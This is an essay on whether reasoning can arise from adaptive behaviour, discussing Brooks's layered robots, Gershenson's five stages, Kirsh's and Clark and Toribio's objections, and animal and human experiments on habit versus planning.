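# Can reasoned behaviour evolve and develop from adaptive behaviour?

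## The question and the terms it needs

Adaptive behaviour is behaviour that an agent, whether an animal or a machine, adjusts to its present surroundings and its own needs, as when it finds food or steers round an obstacle. Reasoned behaviour is behaviour that an agent chooses by using concepts or other representations, including representations of things that are not present. Animals, infants and simple robots can do a lot through adaptive behaviour alone. Older children and adults also plan, compare options that are not in front of them and draw conclusions. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about how the two relate, especially about whether reasoned behaviour can evolve from adaptive behaviour over generations or develop from it within a single life.

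A robot and a traveller show the contrast. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that found an open stretch of floor, stayed there until something came near, and then moved away. Two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives. Its movements depended on the echoes its sonar sensors had just picked up. A person packing for a trip cannot sense the weather or the meetings she is packing for, because they are in another place and on another day. She has to work from what she knows or imagines about them.

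In *Behaviour-based Knowledge Systems* (2002), Carlos Gershenson uses the trip as his example of reasoned behaviour and asks, "How can reasoning evolve and develop from adaptive behaviour?" Gershenson, then at the University of Sussex, was writing about artificial intelligence. One tradition in that field had built good models of the robot's kind of competence and another had built good models of the packer's, but few people had tried to combine the two.

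### Layered robots and programs that reason over symbols

The older tradition built knowledge-based systems, programs that reason over facts and rules written in symbols. From the fact that Oslo is cold in January and the rule that cold places call for a coat, such a program can conclude that a January trip to Oslo calls for a coat. Robot builders took a similar approach. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant view in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control into sensing, planning and execution systems. The best-known robot of this kind was Shakey, built in the late 1960s by SRI, a Californian research institute. Shakey used its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, and a planner then worked out a path within the model without further sensing. Brooks (1991) observes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Shakey and its successors moved extremely slowly,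 even in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing else moved, and that perceiving and modelling took far more computation than planning.

Rodney Brooks proposed what is now called a behaviour-based system, a robot or program built from simple sensing-and-acting units that run in parallel. He listed eight levels of competence. At level zero the robot avoids contact with objects, at level one it wanders, and at level two it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At the higher levels it builds maps and plans routes, notices changes, deals with identifiable objects, makes plans that alter the world, and revises those plans according to how objects behave. The builder finishes and debugs one layer, leaves it unchanged, and adds the next on top.

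Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, gives the plainest account of how this worked in the first robot, whose name was Allen. The bottom layer treats each sonar echo as a push away from whatever returned it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. If objects lie at distances d₁, d₂ and so on, in directions u₁, u₂ and so on (arrows of length one pointing from the robot to the object), the total push is, up to a constant,

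F = −(u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + …)

When F is large enough, the robot turns in the direction of F and rolls forward. A separate reflex stops it if something is directly ahead.

The wandering layer produces a new random heading every ten seconds or so. It treats the heading as a pull, adds it to F, and steers the robot in the direction of the sum, which is roughly the original heading adjusted to avoid obstacles. Both layers now issue steering commands, and the upper layer's output connects to the wire that carries the lower layer's commands. Each message from the upper layer blocks those commands for a short period and replaces them. Brooks calls this suppression; a related arrangement, inhibition, blocks the commands without replacing them. When the upper layer's messages stop, the block lapses and the lower layer steers again. The upper layer thus overrides the lower one without altering it, and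 the emergency stop keeps working throughout.

The exploring layer suppresses the random headings in the same way. It selects a distant goal and measures progress from the turning of the wheels, because the avoidance layer may push the robot off course. When people stepped in front of Allen, it detoured and still reached its goal. When a sonar error placed the goal behind a wall, the robot stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out, and stayed there until its idleness triggered another unit to start a new search. By 1986 Brooks had built levels zero and one and part of level two, using sonar in place of an unfinished vision program. He had not yet built anything on his list that would count as reasoned behaviour.

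### Policy, representation, world model

A policy is the rule, learned or built in, that maps an agent's situation to its action. Allen's designers built its policy in, while an animal may inherit one or learn it by trial and error. Control is reactive when present sensing, with at most a little internal state, determines the next action. Allen's two lower layers fit that description, but its exploring layer fits it less well because it holds on to a goal while the robot travels.

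A later robot from the same laboratory showed how much reactive control can achieve and how easily it misleads an onlooker. Jonathan Connell programmed the robot, Herbert, to wander about offices, find soda cans, pick them up and carry them back to where it had started. Herbert kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour-producing units sent one another no messages. The arm began to move when its sensors registered that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so a person could hand the robot a can. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after going south through a doorway. It had one set of rules for when its fingers were open and another for when they were closed on a can. As Brooks remarks, Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps, but it did neither.

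A representation is an inner state that stands in for something and can guide behaviour when that thing is absent. Brooks describes Allen's pushes as its internal representation of obstacles, but a push disappears with its echo, so it does not meet this definition. The map in Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in the same group, does. As Toto followed walls, it assigned a small sub-network to each new landmark and linked the sub-networks of neighbouring landmarks. To send the robot somewhere, a higher layer excited the sub-network for that place. The excitation spread along the links, adding up the length of the path, until it reached the sub-network for the robot's current position, where it gave a recommended direction of travel. Toto could therefore set off towards a place that it could not sense.

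Toto's map also predicted which landmark should come next, so it is close to a world model in the modern sense. Such a model is a learned predictor of how the surroundings change after actions, and an agent can use it for planning. Brooks uses the phrase in an older sense, for the geometrical description of a room that Shakey assembled. That kind of description helps a planner but does not by itself predict what an action will change. Planning usually involves deliberation, which means comparing the likely outcomes of possible actions before taking one. The packer deliberates when she pictures arriving without a coat. Toto's network came close to deliberation when it found the shortest of several routes before the robot moved. Brooks counted this as planning, though of a different sort from the plans of traditional artificial intelligence.

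### Gershenson's ladder and his five stages

Gershenson orders five types of behaviour by what determines them. Vegetative behaviours, such as breathing, go on by default. Reflexes, such as a reaction to pain, occur whenever their trigger is present. Reactive behaviours, such as patterns of locomotion, also depend on outside stimuli, sometimes a sequence of them, but the animal has to select among these behaviours. Motivated behaviours depend on an internal condition as well, so that an animal explores for food when it is hungry. Reasoned behaviours depend on the manipulation of abstract concepts or representations, and Gershenson thinks they very probably need language. He held that behaviour-based systems had modelled the first four types and knowledge-based systems the fifth.

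Gershenson admits that the borders are fuzzy. The steps also differ in size. A designer could add hunger to Allen as one more signal on one more wire, but it is disputed whether a similar addition could ever yield reasoning. In a later paper, *On the Notion of Cognition*, he goes further and argues that reasoning and behaviour are descriptions that observers apply to a system, since one can describe a chess player in terms of conditioning and a bacterium in terms of intentions. That is true of descriptions, but the definition of reasoned behaviour used here concerns what goes on inside a system. Anyone who inspected Herbert's circuits could establish that it stored no map, whatever it looked like from outside.

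For the route up the ladder, Gershenson proposes five stages:

1. The creature forms concepts, by which he means generalisations from perceptions or from other concepts. A kitten that has played with one ball of paper treats the next one accordingly.
2. It grounds those concepts in action, so that they acquire meaning from their use.
3. It shares them with others through language.
4. It manipulates them, which gives it a working logic and lets it infer and predict.
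5. The group passes them on and accumulates them as culture.

Gershenson holds that the third and fourth stages could come in either order, and that knowledge grows a little with each stage. Other researchers had modelled most of the stages separately, and his own simulated animals had reached the second. He deliberately uses an undemanding notion of a concept. In his view, a frog that snaps at anything small and dark has a concept, but not the concept of a fly, because it cannot see the difference between flies and similar objects and does not need to in its niche. Philosophers often define concepts more strictly, which would make the first stage much harder to reach.

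Gershenson supports the sequence by removing its stages one at a time, starting with the last. Without culture, people could not build on earlier generations; without language, each person would know only what they had learned alone; without manipulating concepts, nobody could infer or predict; and without concepts, only reactive behaviour would remain. This is a fair account of what each stage contributes to human knowledge, but it does not show that any stage gives rise to the next.

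### Evolving, developing and "epigenetic"

Gershenson asks about both evolution and development. Evolution changes a population over generations, as some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. Development changes one individual during its life, through growth, learning and social contact. Either process could account for much of reasoned behaviour without the other. Evolution might produce an animal whose concepts come largely from the wiring it has before birth, a possibility that Gershenson accepts for some concepts. Or it might supply only a general ability to learn, leaving each infant to build up its own reasoning. His five stages deal almost entirely with development. He says he assumes that the ability to form concepts has already evolved, and even his final stage, which he calls the evolution of concepts, refers to culture rather than genes.

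This is also the sense of "epigenetic" in his subtitle, *An Epigenetic Path from Behaviour to Knowledge*. Biologists use the word for processes such as the one in which a hormone's concentration regulates its own receptors and so adjusts the body to its circumstances. *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots* (Lones, Lewis and Cañamero, 2018) takes this process as its model. The roboticists whom Gershenson joined meant something broader. In their *Introduction* to the first workshop on epigenetic robotics, Zlatev and Balkenius (2001) held that true intelligence requires a body, a physical and social setting, and a long developmental process in which interaction with that setting produces increasingly complex cognitive structures. Two years later, in their *Introduction* to the third workshop, Berthouze and Prince noted that the field used the term in much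 the same sense as "developmental". An epigenetic path to reasoning is therefore a developmental one, and the phrase implies nothing in particular about genes.

### Four claims that often run together

People who say that reasoning grows out of adaptive behaviour may mean that it came later in evolution, that it comes later in each child, that it consists of the same machinery as adaptive behaviour in extended or reused form, or that anyone building it must start from adaptive behaviour. Gershenson uses all four meanings within a few pages. He argues that higher behaviours evolved and developed from lower ones, on the grounds that no animal has the higher without the lower and that children, as the psychologist Jean Piaget described them, pass through lower stages first. He adds that the higher types are in many cases complex variants of the lower, and he concludes that builders should work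 from the bottom up.

By Brooks's dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates about 550 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that reason and language must be rather simple once a creature can move about, sense and survive. The dates establish the order in which these things appeared, but not that the late steps were easy, since we would also expect a long wait followed by rapid change if reasoning had required a rare invention. Brooks considers this reading, in which symbols are the key invention, and replies that mobile robots built on symbols performed worse than his own. His reply concerns how robots should get around a room and leaves open where reasoning comes from.

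The order in which abilities appear also doesn't show what reasoning is made of. Children walk years before they reach puberty, but puberty does not develop out of walking. In a closer example from robotics, around 1990 several groups built a symbolic planner on top of a reactive system in the same machine. The reactive part controlled moment-to-moment movement, much as the older parts of an animal's repertoire might, while the planner was a different kind of program. Brains could have come about in a similar way, with new machinery added to old, and reasoning would still appear late in both evolution and child development.

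Brooks disliked those hybrids and fully accepted the claim of shared machinery. The goal-seeking layer of his robot Allen used the same kind of units as its reflexes, and he expected that thought would not need to be programmed separately but "will emerge" as robots dealt with a more complex world. One such layer is weak evidence for that. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied that there is a limit to how far a creature without concepts can go. The philosopher Andy Clark considered the disagreement a central problem for cognitive science. In *Cognitive incrementalism* (2000), he asked whether a smooth, incremental route leads from basic perception and action to abstract thought. A year later, in *Reasons, robots and the extended mind*, he distinguished the view that a series of tweaks to basic adaptive responses leads fairly directly to human rationality from the view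 that advanced reason is at best an indirect product of such tweaks. The second view is compatible with everything in Brooks's timetable.

The claim of a single route is the hardest to defend, because the history of artificial intelligence ran the other way. Knowledge-based systems came first, and Gershenson regards them as acceptable models of reasoned behaviour, although none of them had first performed an adaptive behaviour such as avoiding a wall. Their builders ran into difficulty when they tried to work down from reasoning to what animals do. *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, argues that even research on complete agents in real environments does not require robots, since an operating system or a database can serve as the environment. Gershenson calls the development of behaviour-based knowledge systems a necessary condition for higher cognition, in both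 natural and artificial systems, but elsewhere he calls it the "most viable path" to understanding intelligence. The second, weaker claim is reasonable, because a program whose author typed in its knowledge explains little about how knowledge arises. To defend the stronger claim, he would need a reason to deny that such programs reason at all, and he gives none.

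## The objection that reactions never add up to reasoning

Gershenson's account, in which reasoned behaviour develops from adaptive behaviour, would fail if there were a gap between the two that no amount of adaptive behaviour could fill. Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in 1991 that there is such a gap. He was answering the view, which he attributes to Brooks, that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts and runs on control mechanisms that people share with insects. He accepts much of this view. He places walking, juggling and tying shoelaces near one end of a continuum and chess and mathematics near the other, and treats the point where thought becomes necessary as an open question.

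Kirsh's notion of a concept is stricter than Gershenson's. A creature with the concept of red can pick out what several red things share, consider whether something else might have the same property, and combine that property with others. It understands that both apples and paint can be red. It can also recognise an individual again, as people do when they realise that the person in the mirror is the person across the room. Gershenson's fly-snapping frog need not be able to do any of this.

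### Why a jigsaw puzzle needs no plan

Kirsh calls behaviour situation-determined when an agent can tell what to do from what it perceives, without reasoning. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. At any moment several pieces would fit somewhere, so there is no single next move, and a fixed link between stimulus and response could not explain what the player does. She looks for a corner or curve that matches a gap. If five pieces look equally likely, she can try one, and how it fails to fit shows her which feature to look for in the others. An expert may spot the feature without the trial.

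The method works because a piece that fits now will still be right at the end and will never stop a later piece from fitting, so the player need consider only the gap in front of her. A chess player can't do that, because a capture that looks good now may lose the game ten moves later.

Kirsh concludes from this that situation-determined activity has a real chance of success only where the creature can perceive enough cues from its current position, and where those cues lead it to actions without irreversible bad effects. Brooks's robot Allen operated in such a world, where getting stuck at a wall only delayed it. Where mistakes can do lasting harm, a creature has to represent several courses of action to find out which end in traps or loops.

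Detecting the cues can take very little computation. A robot might recognise doors by a top right corner and a bottom left corner, correctly positioned relative to each other, as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a new kind of door. Kirsh thinks finding such cues is the hard part of the designer's job, and he expects there to be more of them than anyone had supposed.

### Tasks that perception alone cannot settle

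Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that are likely to fail his condition:

- activities that involve other agents, because they often require predicting what those agents will do;
- activities that respond to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as taking precautions now against a later danger;
- activities that require an objective view of a situation, such as following a new recipe, taking advice or adapting a strategy that worked elsewhere;
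- activities that require some problem solving, such as working out how much paper will wrap a parcel, or rearranging a refrigerator to make room for a pot;
- creative activities that no stimulus prompts, including much of language, music and mime.

Making tea for guests mixes both sorts of control. The host has to match the water, tea, cups, saucers and biscuits to the number of people. Once these are laid out, pouring and stirring can proceed much as Herbert's can-collecting did. Loading the tray requires foresight again, because a good arrangement depends on how many items are still to come, how well they will stack, and whether the load will stay stable on the way to the parlour. Kirsh accepts that the whole task depends on reliable low-level control, but he denies that such control can organise it.

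The difficulty over an objective view is that reactive control works with facts about the agent's own position, such as "something is close on my left", while people usually give advice from no particular position. A unit wired to a sonar sensor could not process such advice. Advice can also change what someone expects to see. A person who hears that a friend has broken his legs will look for someone on crutches and may recognise the friend from far away.

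These kinds of task do not all support Kirsh equally well. By definition, a task that requires reasoning or recall is not situation-determined, so his argument depends on whether the listed activities do require them. Some animals deal with other agents by reacting quickly, as a fly does when a hand looms over it. A young squirrel that has never lived through a winter buries nuts in autumn. Kirsh allows for such cases when he says that a creature may be "pre-tuned to the future" instead of thinking about it. He also allows that a few linked finite-state machines could be enough where the future follows from the present in a simple way. These machines, the units of Brooks's robots, each have a fixed number of states and change state according to their input. Reacting to present cues is harder when the future branches, because the same cues then favour different actions on different branches.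 For a traveller packing for a trip, the same forecast may call for a coat or for a smaller bag, depending on which meetings go ahead.

### Learning, competing desires and repairs

Another argument is that a learner needs abstract descriptions to notice that two tasks are alike. Suppose a designer tunes a robot's hand to grasp soda cans by responding to a red streak and a shiny round surface. That skill will not carry over to a coffee cup, although the two tasks are nearly the same, because cans and cups differ in most of their fine details and resemble each other only under a more abstract description. Storing the right grasp for every object would be impractical, since ten grades each of shape, hardness, smoothness and weight would already require a table of 10,000 entries.

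Kirsh aimed this argument at robots whose units a person had tuned by hand. A neural network trained on many cans and cups can find the features they share without a designer, so the argument doesn't rule out learned reactive control. It does show that something between raw sensing and action has to capture what the objects have in common. Kirsh calls this an intermediate representation and distinguishes it from a concept, since a creature may use an object's centre of mass to guide its grip without being able to think about centres of mass.

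Kirsh next considers competing desires. A simple robot could choose its food on what he calls the refrigerator model, opening the door and taking whatever satisfies its strongest need, with hunger and thirst building up like charge in a capacitor. Kirsh imagines a choice between a dismal breakfast now and a voucher for a five-course lunch. He would take the voucher, although it does nothing for his present hunger. People also consider taste, appearance, comfort and diet, and no fixed ranking of needs reproduces the way they trade them off. He concludes that an agent with many desires must deliberate, and that to do so it needs representations of lasting states of affairs. This only partly follows, because a reactive system could give each visible option a score that adds up many considerations, with no fixed ranking among them. The voucher is harder for such a system to handle, because its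 value lies in a meal that is not yet present.

His example of recovery after failure is a radio repairer who, when the standard adjustments don't work, reasons about what could be causing the fault. The same symptom can call for different repairs, so the repairer has to guess and test. A system built from finite-state machines would need a state for every guess, and twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a radio give more than a million combinations. A memory needs only twenty separate entries to represent as many combinations, and a rule about one entry holds whatever the other nineteen contain. Brooks's machines have no such memory, so the designer would have to work out the answers beforehand and wire them in.

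Brooks's best reason for doing without concepts was that retrieving organised memories might take too long for a creature in a moving world. Kirsh replies that people composing a sentence choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, so at least one activity that depends on concepts is fast. He admits he has only intuitions about how many other such activities are fast.

### "Not enough" and "cannot grow"

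The objection that reactions never add up to reasoning may mean that a system made only of reactive layers cannot do everything a reasoning person does, or that reasoning cannot evolve or develop from such layers. Kirsh argues for the first claim, and his case is strong for tasks such as laying out tea or repairing a radio. He gives no argument for the second.

Some of Kirsh's remarks count against that idea. He writes that human newborns largely lack the abilities that go with concepts but soon acquire them. He also writes that dogs may have elements of these abilities, chimpanzees certainly have them, and praying mantises certainly do not. If so, every user of concepts was once an infant with hardly any of these abilities, and had ancestors with none. Kirsh doesn't explain how the change happens, and his arguments are equally consistent with old machinery being reworked and new machinery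 being added.

They do count against one method of growth, Brooks's practice of adding new layers without altering the old ones. If each layer responds to its own narrow cues, a new one cannot use a general description of the world from the layers below, because they contain none. Evolution and learning are not restricted in this way, since they can alter old parts, copy them and put them to new uses. Even in Brooks's laboratory, Toto's map of landmarks consisted of the same kind of units as its reflexes. This shows that representations can be built from the same kind of parts as reactive machinery, but not that they can arise without a designer, because Matarić designed the units that held the map.

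Kirsh also offers a different explanation for the evolutionary timetable that Brooks relied on. He suggests that language let people store precise information and pass it on, and that culture transmits information much faster than genes do. On this account, reasoning developed quickly because it had begun to develop through culture instead of genes, so its speed is little evidence of how hard the earlier steps were.

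Brooks replied in 1997 with *From earwigs to humans*, whose title plays on Kirsh's. He acknowledged that behaviour-based robotics had so far mostly emulated the locomotion and navigation of insects, and had done very little on the skilled handling of objects. He still expected that trying to scale up to human intelligence would lead to something very different from traditional artificial intelligence, and he was pursuing that aim with a humanoid robot, Cog. His reply offers a research programme more than a rebuttal. It in effect concedes that insect-level robots had not reached reasoning, but maintains that a more humanlike body and social contact would help a robot to do so.

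### Thinking about the absent and the abstract

Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, sharpened the objection and gave it the name that philosophers still use. Their opponents were anti-representationalists, who hold that the sciences of the mind can do without inner representations. Clark and Toribio granted that some robots and simulated insects worked without representations, but replied that these machines had faced only problems in which the surroundings supplied a usable signal. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these concern absent things, such as tomorrow morning's coffee, which send the thinker no signal. Others concern abstract things, whose signals share nothing simple that a creature could respond to. For example, a ring, a robe and a staff may all belong to the pope, but they look nothing alike, and nothing in their appearance shows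 that they are his.

Clark and Toribio take their animal example from macaques. A monkey that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, so other monkeys have good reason to leave it alone, and they do so long after the grooming they saw is over. Clark and Toribio infer that the monkeys probably carry some inner record of who has groomed whom and who ranks where. Such a record would stand in for something absent, but it need not be a concept in Kirsh's sense, because a monkey might use it without being able to combine it freely with other ideas. Clark and Toribio therefore ask anti-representationalists to explain less than Kirsh does, and the monkeys' behaviour suggests that there may be intermediate stages between reacting and reasoning.

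Clark and Toribio don't claim to have proved that dealing with absent or abstract things requires representations. They say it is not "simply inconceivable" that such abilities might be explained without them. *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (Facchin, 2026) stresses this point against a common misreading, though Facchin is himself an anti-representationalist. Clark and Toribio object that nobody had yet produced such an explanation, and that success with wall-avoiding robots was no evidence that anybody would. Philosophers who reply that non-representational theories are not necessarily limited are therefore right, but they are answering a stronger claim than Clark and Toribio made. The challenge is empirical, so meeting it requires a working explanation of a representation-hungry task. Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* takes up agency that extends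 over time. Plans give the challenge much of its force, since a person can pursue one for months while nothing in view indicates the goal.

### Is the information really missing?

The challenge depends on the assumption that when a thing sends no signal, nothing else nearby generally carries information about it. Facchin thinks this is false. His main illustration is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, some 60 kilometres away. She cannot see it from there, and she has no map of the city in her head. She takes a train to the central station, boards the yellow metro line, counts three stops, climbs the stairs and finds the cathedral in front of her. She can get the information she needs at each stage from signs, metro maps, her phone or a passer-by.

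Other people arrange their surroundings for the same purpose. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks so that they don't have to remember it. Some animals do something similar. Facchin mentions wasps that chemically mark the places they have searched and so need no inner record of them. Kirsh had already observed that animals can tell by scent whether they have visited a spot, while humans, who evolved to rely on sight more than smell, have to recognise a place from a new angle when they retrace their steps.

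Facchin also describes robots with no memory store that learned to solve T-mazes. In the usual form of this task, a robot meets a signal in a corridor and must turn left or right at the far end depending on the signal. The robots kept the information in their position relative to the walls. In another of his examples, Gorman and Sejnowski trained a neural network in 1988 to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes, though nobody could find a single feature that distinguished the two. A version with no middle layer still did well. Philosophers usually look for a network's representations in the middle layers, so this version seems to have handled an abstract target without representations.

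That result is a good reason not to count every untidy signal as a case of hunger, but it doesn't extend to the pope's belongings. The sonar echoes contained a pattern that separated rocks from mines, and the network found it. No one can tell who owns a ring from its shape and colour, however carefully they examine it.

The example of Benedetta supports Facchin's argument less than it seems to. Critics ask why she follows the signs to the metro and ignores those to the toilets, and how she understands any of them. Facchin answers that these questions call for an account of her inner workings, whereas he wants only to show that the information is available. He adds that some systems can select information without representations, such as Barbara Webb's robot cricket, which is built so that only the song of a male cricket gets through. But the robot always responds to the same song, whereas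 Benedetta wanted the cathedral today and may want the airport tomorrow, so something in her has to keep track of which place she is trying to reach. The signs were also made by people who could already reason about absent places, so they help to explain how a modern traveller gets about, but not how people became able to make signs.

The assumption that Facchin attacks is also stronger than Clark and Toribio need. Their opponents hold that no mental process involves representations, so a single class of exceptions is enough to refute them, however often the surroundings help with other processes. Facchin sets dreaming aside because people do not typically think so passively or with so little help from their surroundings. That is a fair answer to the claim that surroundings are usually uninformative, but anti-representationalists must still explain dreams, memories and silent planning.

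His argument about the macaques is stronger. Researchers who compare animal minds follow Morgan's canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher ability if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Monkeys that are friendly with each other spend time close together, and dominant monkeys often display their rank so plainly that untrained people can recognise it. A monkey could therefore learn to associate one animal with another and avoid both, without having a mental representation of the hierarchy.

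Facchin's other argument starts from his opponents' own beliefs. They generally hold that sensory signals are ambiguous, because a small ball nearby and a large one farther off can cast the same image on the eye, and that signals from the moving body reach the brain too late to guide quick movements. By their own standards, then, seeing and moving already deal with abstract or absent things, and since Clark and Toribio concede that robots can see and move without representations, the challenge has been met. A defender can respond that a robot avoiding walls only needs to find out which way to turn, not how large the wall is. Its success shows that some perception depends less on representations than textbooks suppose, but it has no bearing on how someone plans next month's journey.

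### Re-enacting what is absent

In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) try to meet this challenge by defending what they call strict continuity, the thesis that higher forms of cognition develop gradually out of lower, non-representational forms. Their version is radical because they hold that our ancestors never needed to build, store and manipulate inner representations. In their view, higher cognition differs from lower cognition in how far it reaches in time and space. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient already behaves with some regard to what lies ahead, and more complex creatures extend that reach.

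They rely on the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a creature with the right skills, as a chair offers a person somewhere to sit. In their example, one of them has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. The train is absent all afternoon, but the commuter can respond to a watch, an office door and a familiar route, and by responding to each at the right time also responds to the train. Small actions are parts of longer ones, so leaving the office makes sense as part of going home. This describes well how people rely on clocks and habits, but it is less clear what makes a glance at the watch part of catching a train rather than idle curiosity, unless something in the commuter keeps track of the train.

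Kiverstein and Rietveld address this problem with the example of a philosopher who imagines his childhood home in New Jersey, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on the bedroom wall. Nothing around him resembles the house, and he may not have thought of it for decades. They argue that he re-enacts what he did when he saw the poster. He pretends to look at it by bringing about the same readiness for action, without the poster and without moving. If seeing it never involved a representation, they argue, then repeating the act in pretence does not create one. They acknowledge that they cannot yet fully explain creative imagination or abstract thought, though they expect language to be a large part of the explanation of abstract thought. Golonka, a psychologist who also works with ecological explanations, concedes that these explanations have lacked a straightforward vocabulary for such problems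 because they reject representations.

The inference from seeing to imagining is doubtful, because whether something is a stand-in depends on its use and not on its origin. A salt cellar on the table normally represents nothing. If a driver slides it towards the pepper to explain an accident, it represents a car, and it misrepresents the car's position if she puts it on the wrong side of the road. Kiverstein and Rietveld define a representation as a state that stands in for something absent and can get it wrong, and they allow that the man may misremember his house. His re-enactment therefore seems to be a representation. If they conceded this, they would have to give up the claim that nobody needs inner representations, but their continuity thesis would be stronger, because a skill for dealing with a poster on the wall would have become a way of thinking about a poster that is no longer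 there.

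## What a system would have to show

Anyone watching the robot Herbert collect soda cans could have wrongly concluded that it had a map. Psychologists had faced the same difficulty with rats decades earlier, and they got round it by setting problems on which two kinds of learner would behave differently. A model-free learner learns which actions are rewarded and repeats them, and its behaviour is often called habit. A model-based learner learns what its actions lead to and uses that to compute its choice, which is a simple form of planning. The two can look equally competent on familiar problems, but they behave differently when something changes and they have not yet had a chance to learn the effects by acting.

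### Food that arrives late and food that turns bad

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found any, and Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes them as wandering about and making many errors. A third group found food only from day 11. On day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman called this latent learning. He and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had not used it until they had a reason to.

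A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions would have had nothing to strengthen for ten days, and after one rewarded run it should have been about as good as the first group was on its second day. The result is therefore strong evidence that the rats had stored more than a list of successful turns, but weaker evidence about how they used what they had stored. Nobody saw them compare routes before setting off. Ordinary reinforcement could also have taught them part of the route before any food appeared, if they disliked dead ends or welcomed their release at the far end.

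In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, so that these rats no longer wanted them. When returned to the lever, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned from the spoiled food itself that pressing was no longer rewarding. Pressing had also never led directly to illness, so a habit learner, which stores only how rewarding pressing has been, would have pressed as much as the others. After much longer training, rats with the aversion often do, which means that the same movement can be controlled either by habit or by the expected outcome.

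This procedure, outcome devaluation, can give misleading results because a rat that associates the lever with a food it now finds disgusting may avoid the lever without knowing that pressing it produces the food. Experimenters can check for this by using two actions that each earn a different food and devaluing only one of the foods.

### A choice in two steps

Devaluation tests each animal's knowledge only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that tests people on every trial. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. The first choice in each pair was between two options, A and B. Option A led to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a yellow screen 30 per cent of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own chance of paying money.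 The payment chances drifted slowly throughout the experiment, while the 70 and 30 per cent chances of reaching each screen stayed the same.

Let G be the chance of winning with the better option on the green screen, and Y the corresponding chance on the yellow one. A planner values the first choices as follows:

value of A = 0.7 G + 0.3 Y

value of B = 0.3 G + 0.7 Y

Suppose a player estimates both G and Y at 0.5. She chooses A, lands on yellow, the rare outcome, and wins. The win raises her estimate of Y to 0.6. If she plans, A is now worth 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.15 + 0.42 = 0.57, so she should switch to B, which usually leads to yellow. A habit learner credits the choice that came before the win. If A and B both started at 0.5 and each result moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards what happened, A rises to 0.6 and B stays at 0.5, so the habit learner chooses A again.

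If a rare transition ends without a win, both predictions reverse, so the habit learner tends to leave A and the planner tends to stay with it. After a common transition, both repeat the choice if it won and move away if it lost. The planner therefore differs from the habit learner in that the effect of a win on its next choice depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

The players showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice whatever the transition, as habit predicts, and this effect was positive in 14 of the 17 players. The effect of the transition, which planning predicts, was positive in 10. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each player's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent on habit and 39 per cent on planning.

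A person can show the planner's pattern in this task without planning. The transitions never changed, so a player could simply learn the rule "after a win on yellow, choose B". A learner could acquire that rule by trial and error if it treated the last screen and its result as part of its present situation. The habit pattern is also open to doubt. The title of *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* suggests one reason, which is that a person might store "A, then the left-hand option" as a single unit and repeat it after a win. This would look like habit at the first step, however she came to adopt the sequence. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also notes that people had little to gain from planning in the original task, so someone who fails to plan in it may still be able to.

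### Ravens with a stone and a bottle cap

The best-known dispute over planning in animals concerns five hand-raised ravens at Lund University in Sweden. Earlier experiments had suggested that some jays hide food where they will need it the next morning, though *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub-jays passed a test of this kind and Canada jays did not. Jays hide food anyway, and critics suspected a specialised instinct. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore chose two activities that wild ravens do not normally practise, using tools and bartering with people, for *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017).

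Four birds learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone of a particular size into it. Four learned to exchange a token, a bottle cap, for food. They also had a chance to learn that certain other objects were useless. The birds then saw the box when they had no stone, or the experimenter when they had no token. An hour later, in a different place, someone offered them a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trading partner appeared 15 minutes after they chose.

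The ravens chose the right tool and used it on 78.6 per cent of trials. The figure is 86 per cent without the new method of one female, who found a way to open the box without the stone on her ninth trial. In the bartering test the ravens picked the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged about 78 per cent of those tokens. After a 17-hour delay, they succeeded on 89 per cent of tool trials and 96 per cent of bartering trials.

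Kabadayi and Osvath then added a small piece of food to the tray. The birds took this food every time when no stone or token was on offer. When one was on offer but they had to wait 15 minutes to use it, they passed up the food on about 73 per cent of trials in both tests. When they could use the object straight away, they passed up the food on every trial. Kabadayi and Osvath took this difference as a sign that the birds weighed how far off the reward was. They also stressed that every bird chose the useful object on its first trial, before it had experienced the delay, and concluded that habit could not explain the results.

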